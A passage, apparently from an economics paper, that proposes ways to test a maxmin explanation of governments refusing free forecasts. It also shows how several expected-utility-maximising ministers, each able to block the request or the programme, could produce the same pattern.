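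Researchers could learn more from officials' internal papers. There would be direct evidence for the maxmin account if minutes or advice showed someone arguing that a forecast might cause the government to cancel a worthwhile programme. Legal advice against keeping a forecast on file would be direct evidence for exposure. Researchers could also test the offers on officials in an experiment, varying whether the forecast is private and whether the response is fixed. The offer would have to come before the news, unlike in the Heidelberg experiment.

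A government could pass every test even if none of its ministers followed the maxmin rule. Suppose several ministers share power, and any of them can block a request for a forecast or the programme. One minister thinks the forecasters are little better than guessing. She knows that a colleague who trusts them will block the programme if they say "no harm", so she blocks the request. She would drop her objection if the programme could not be cancelled. Each minister assigns a single probability to each event and maximises expected utility, yet the government turns down a free, private forecast and accepts it once the response is fixed.
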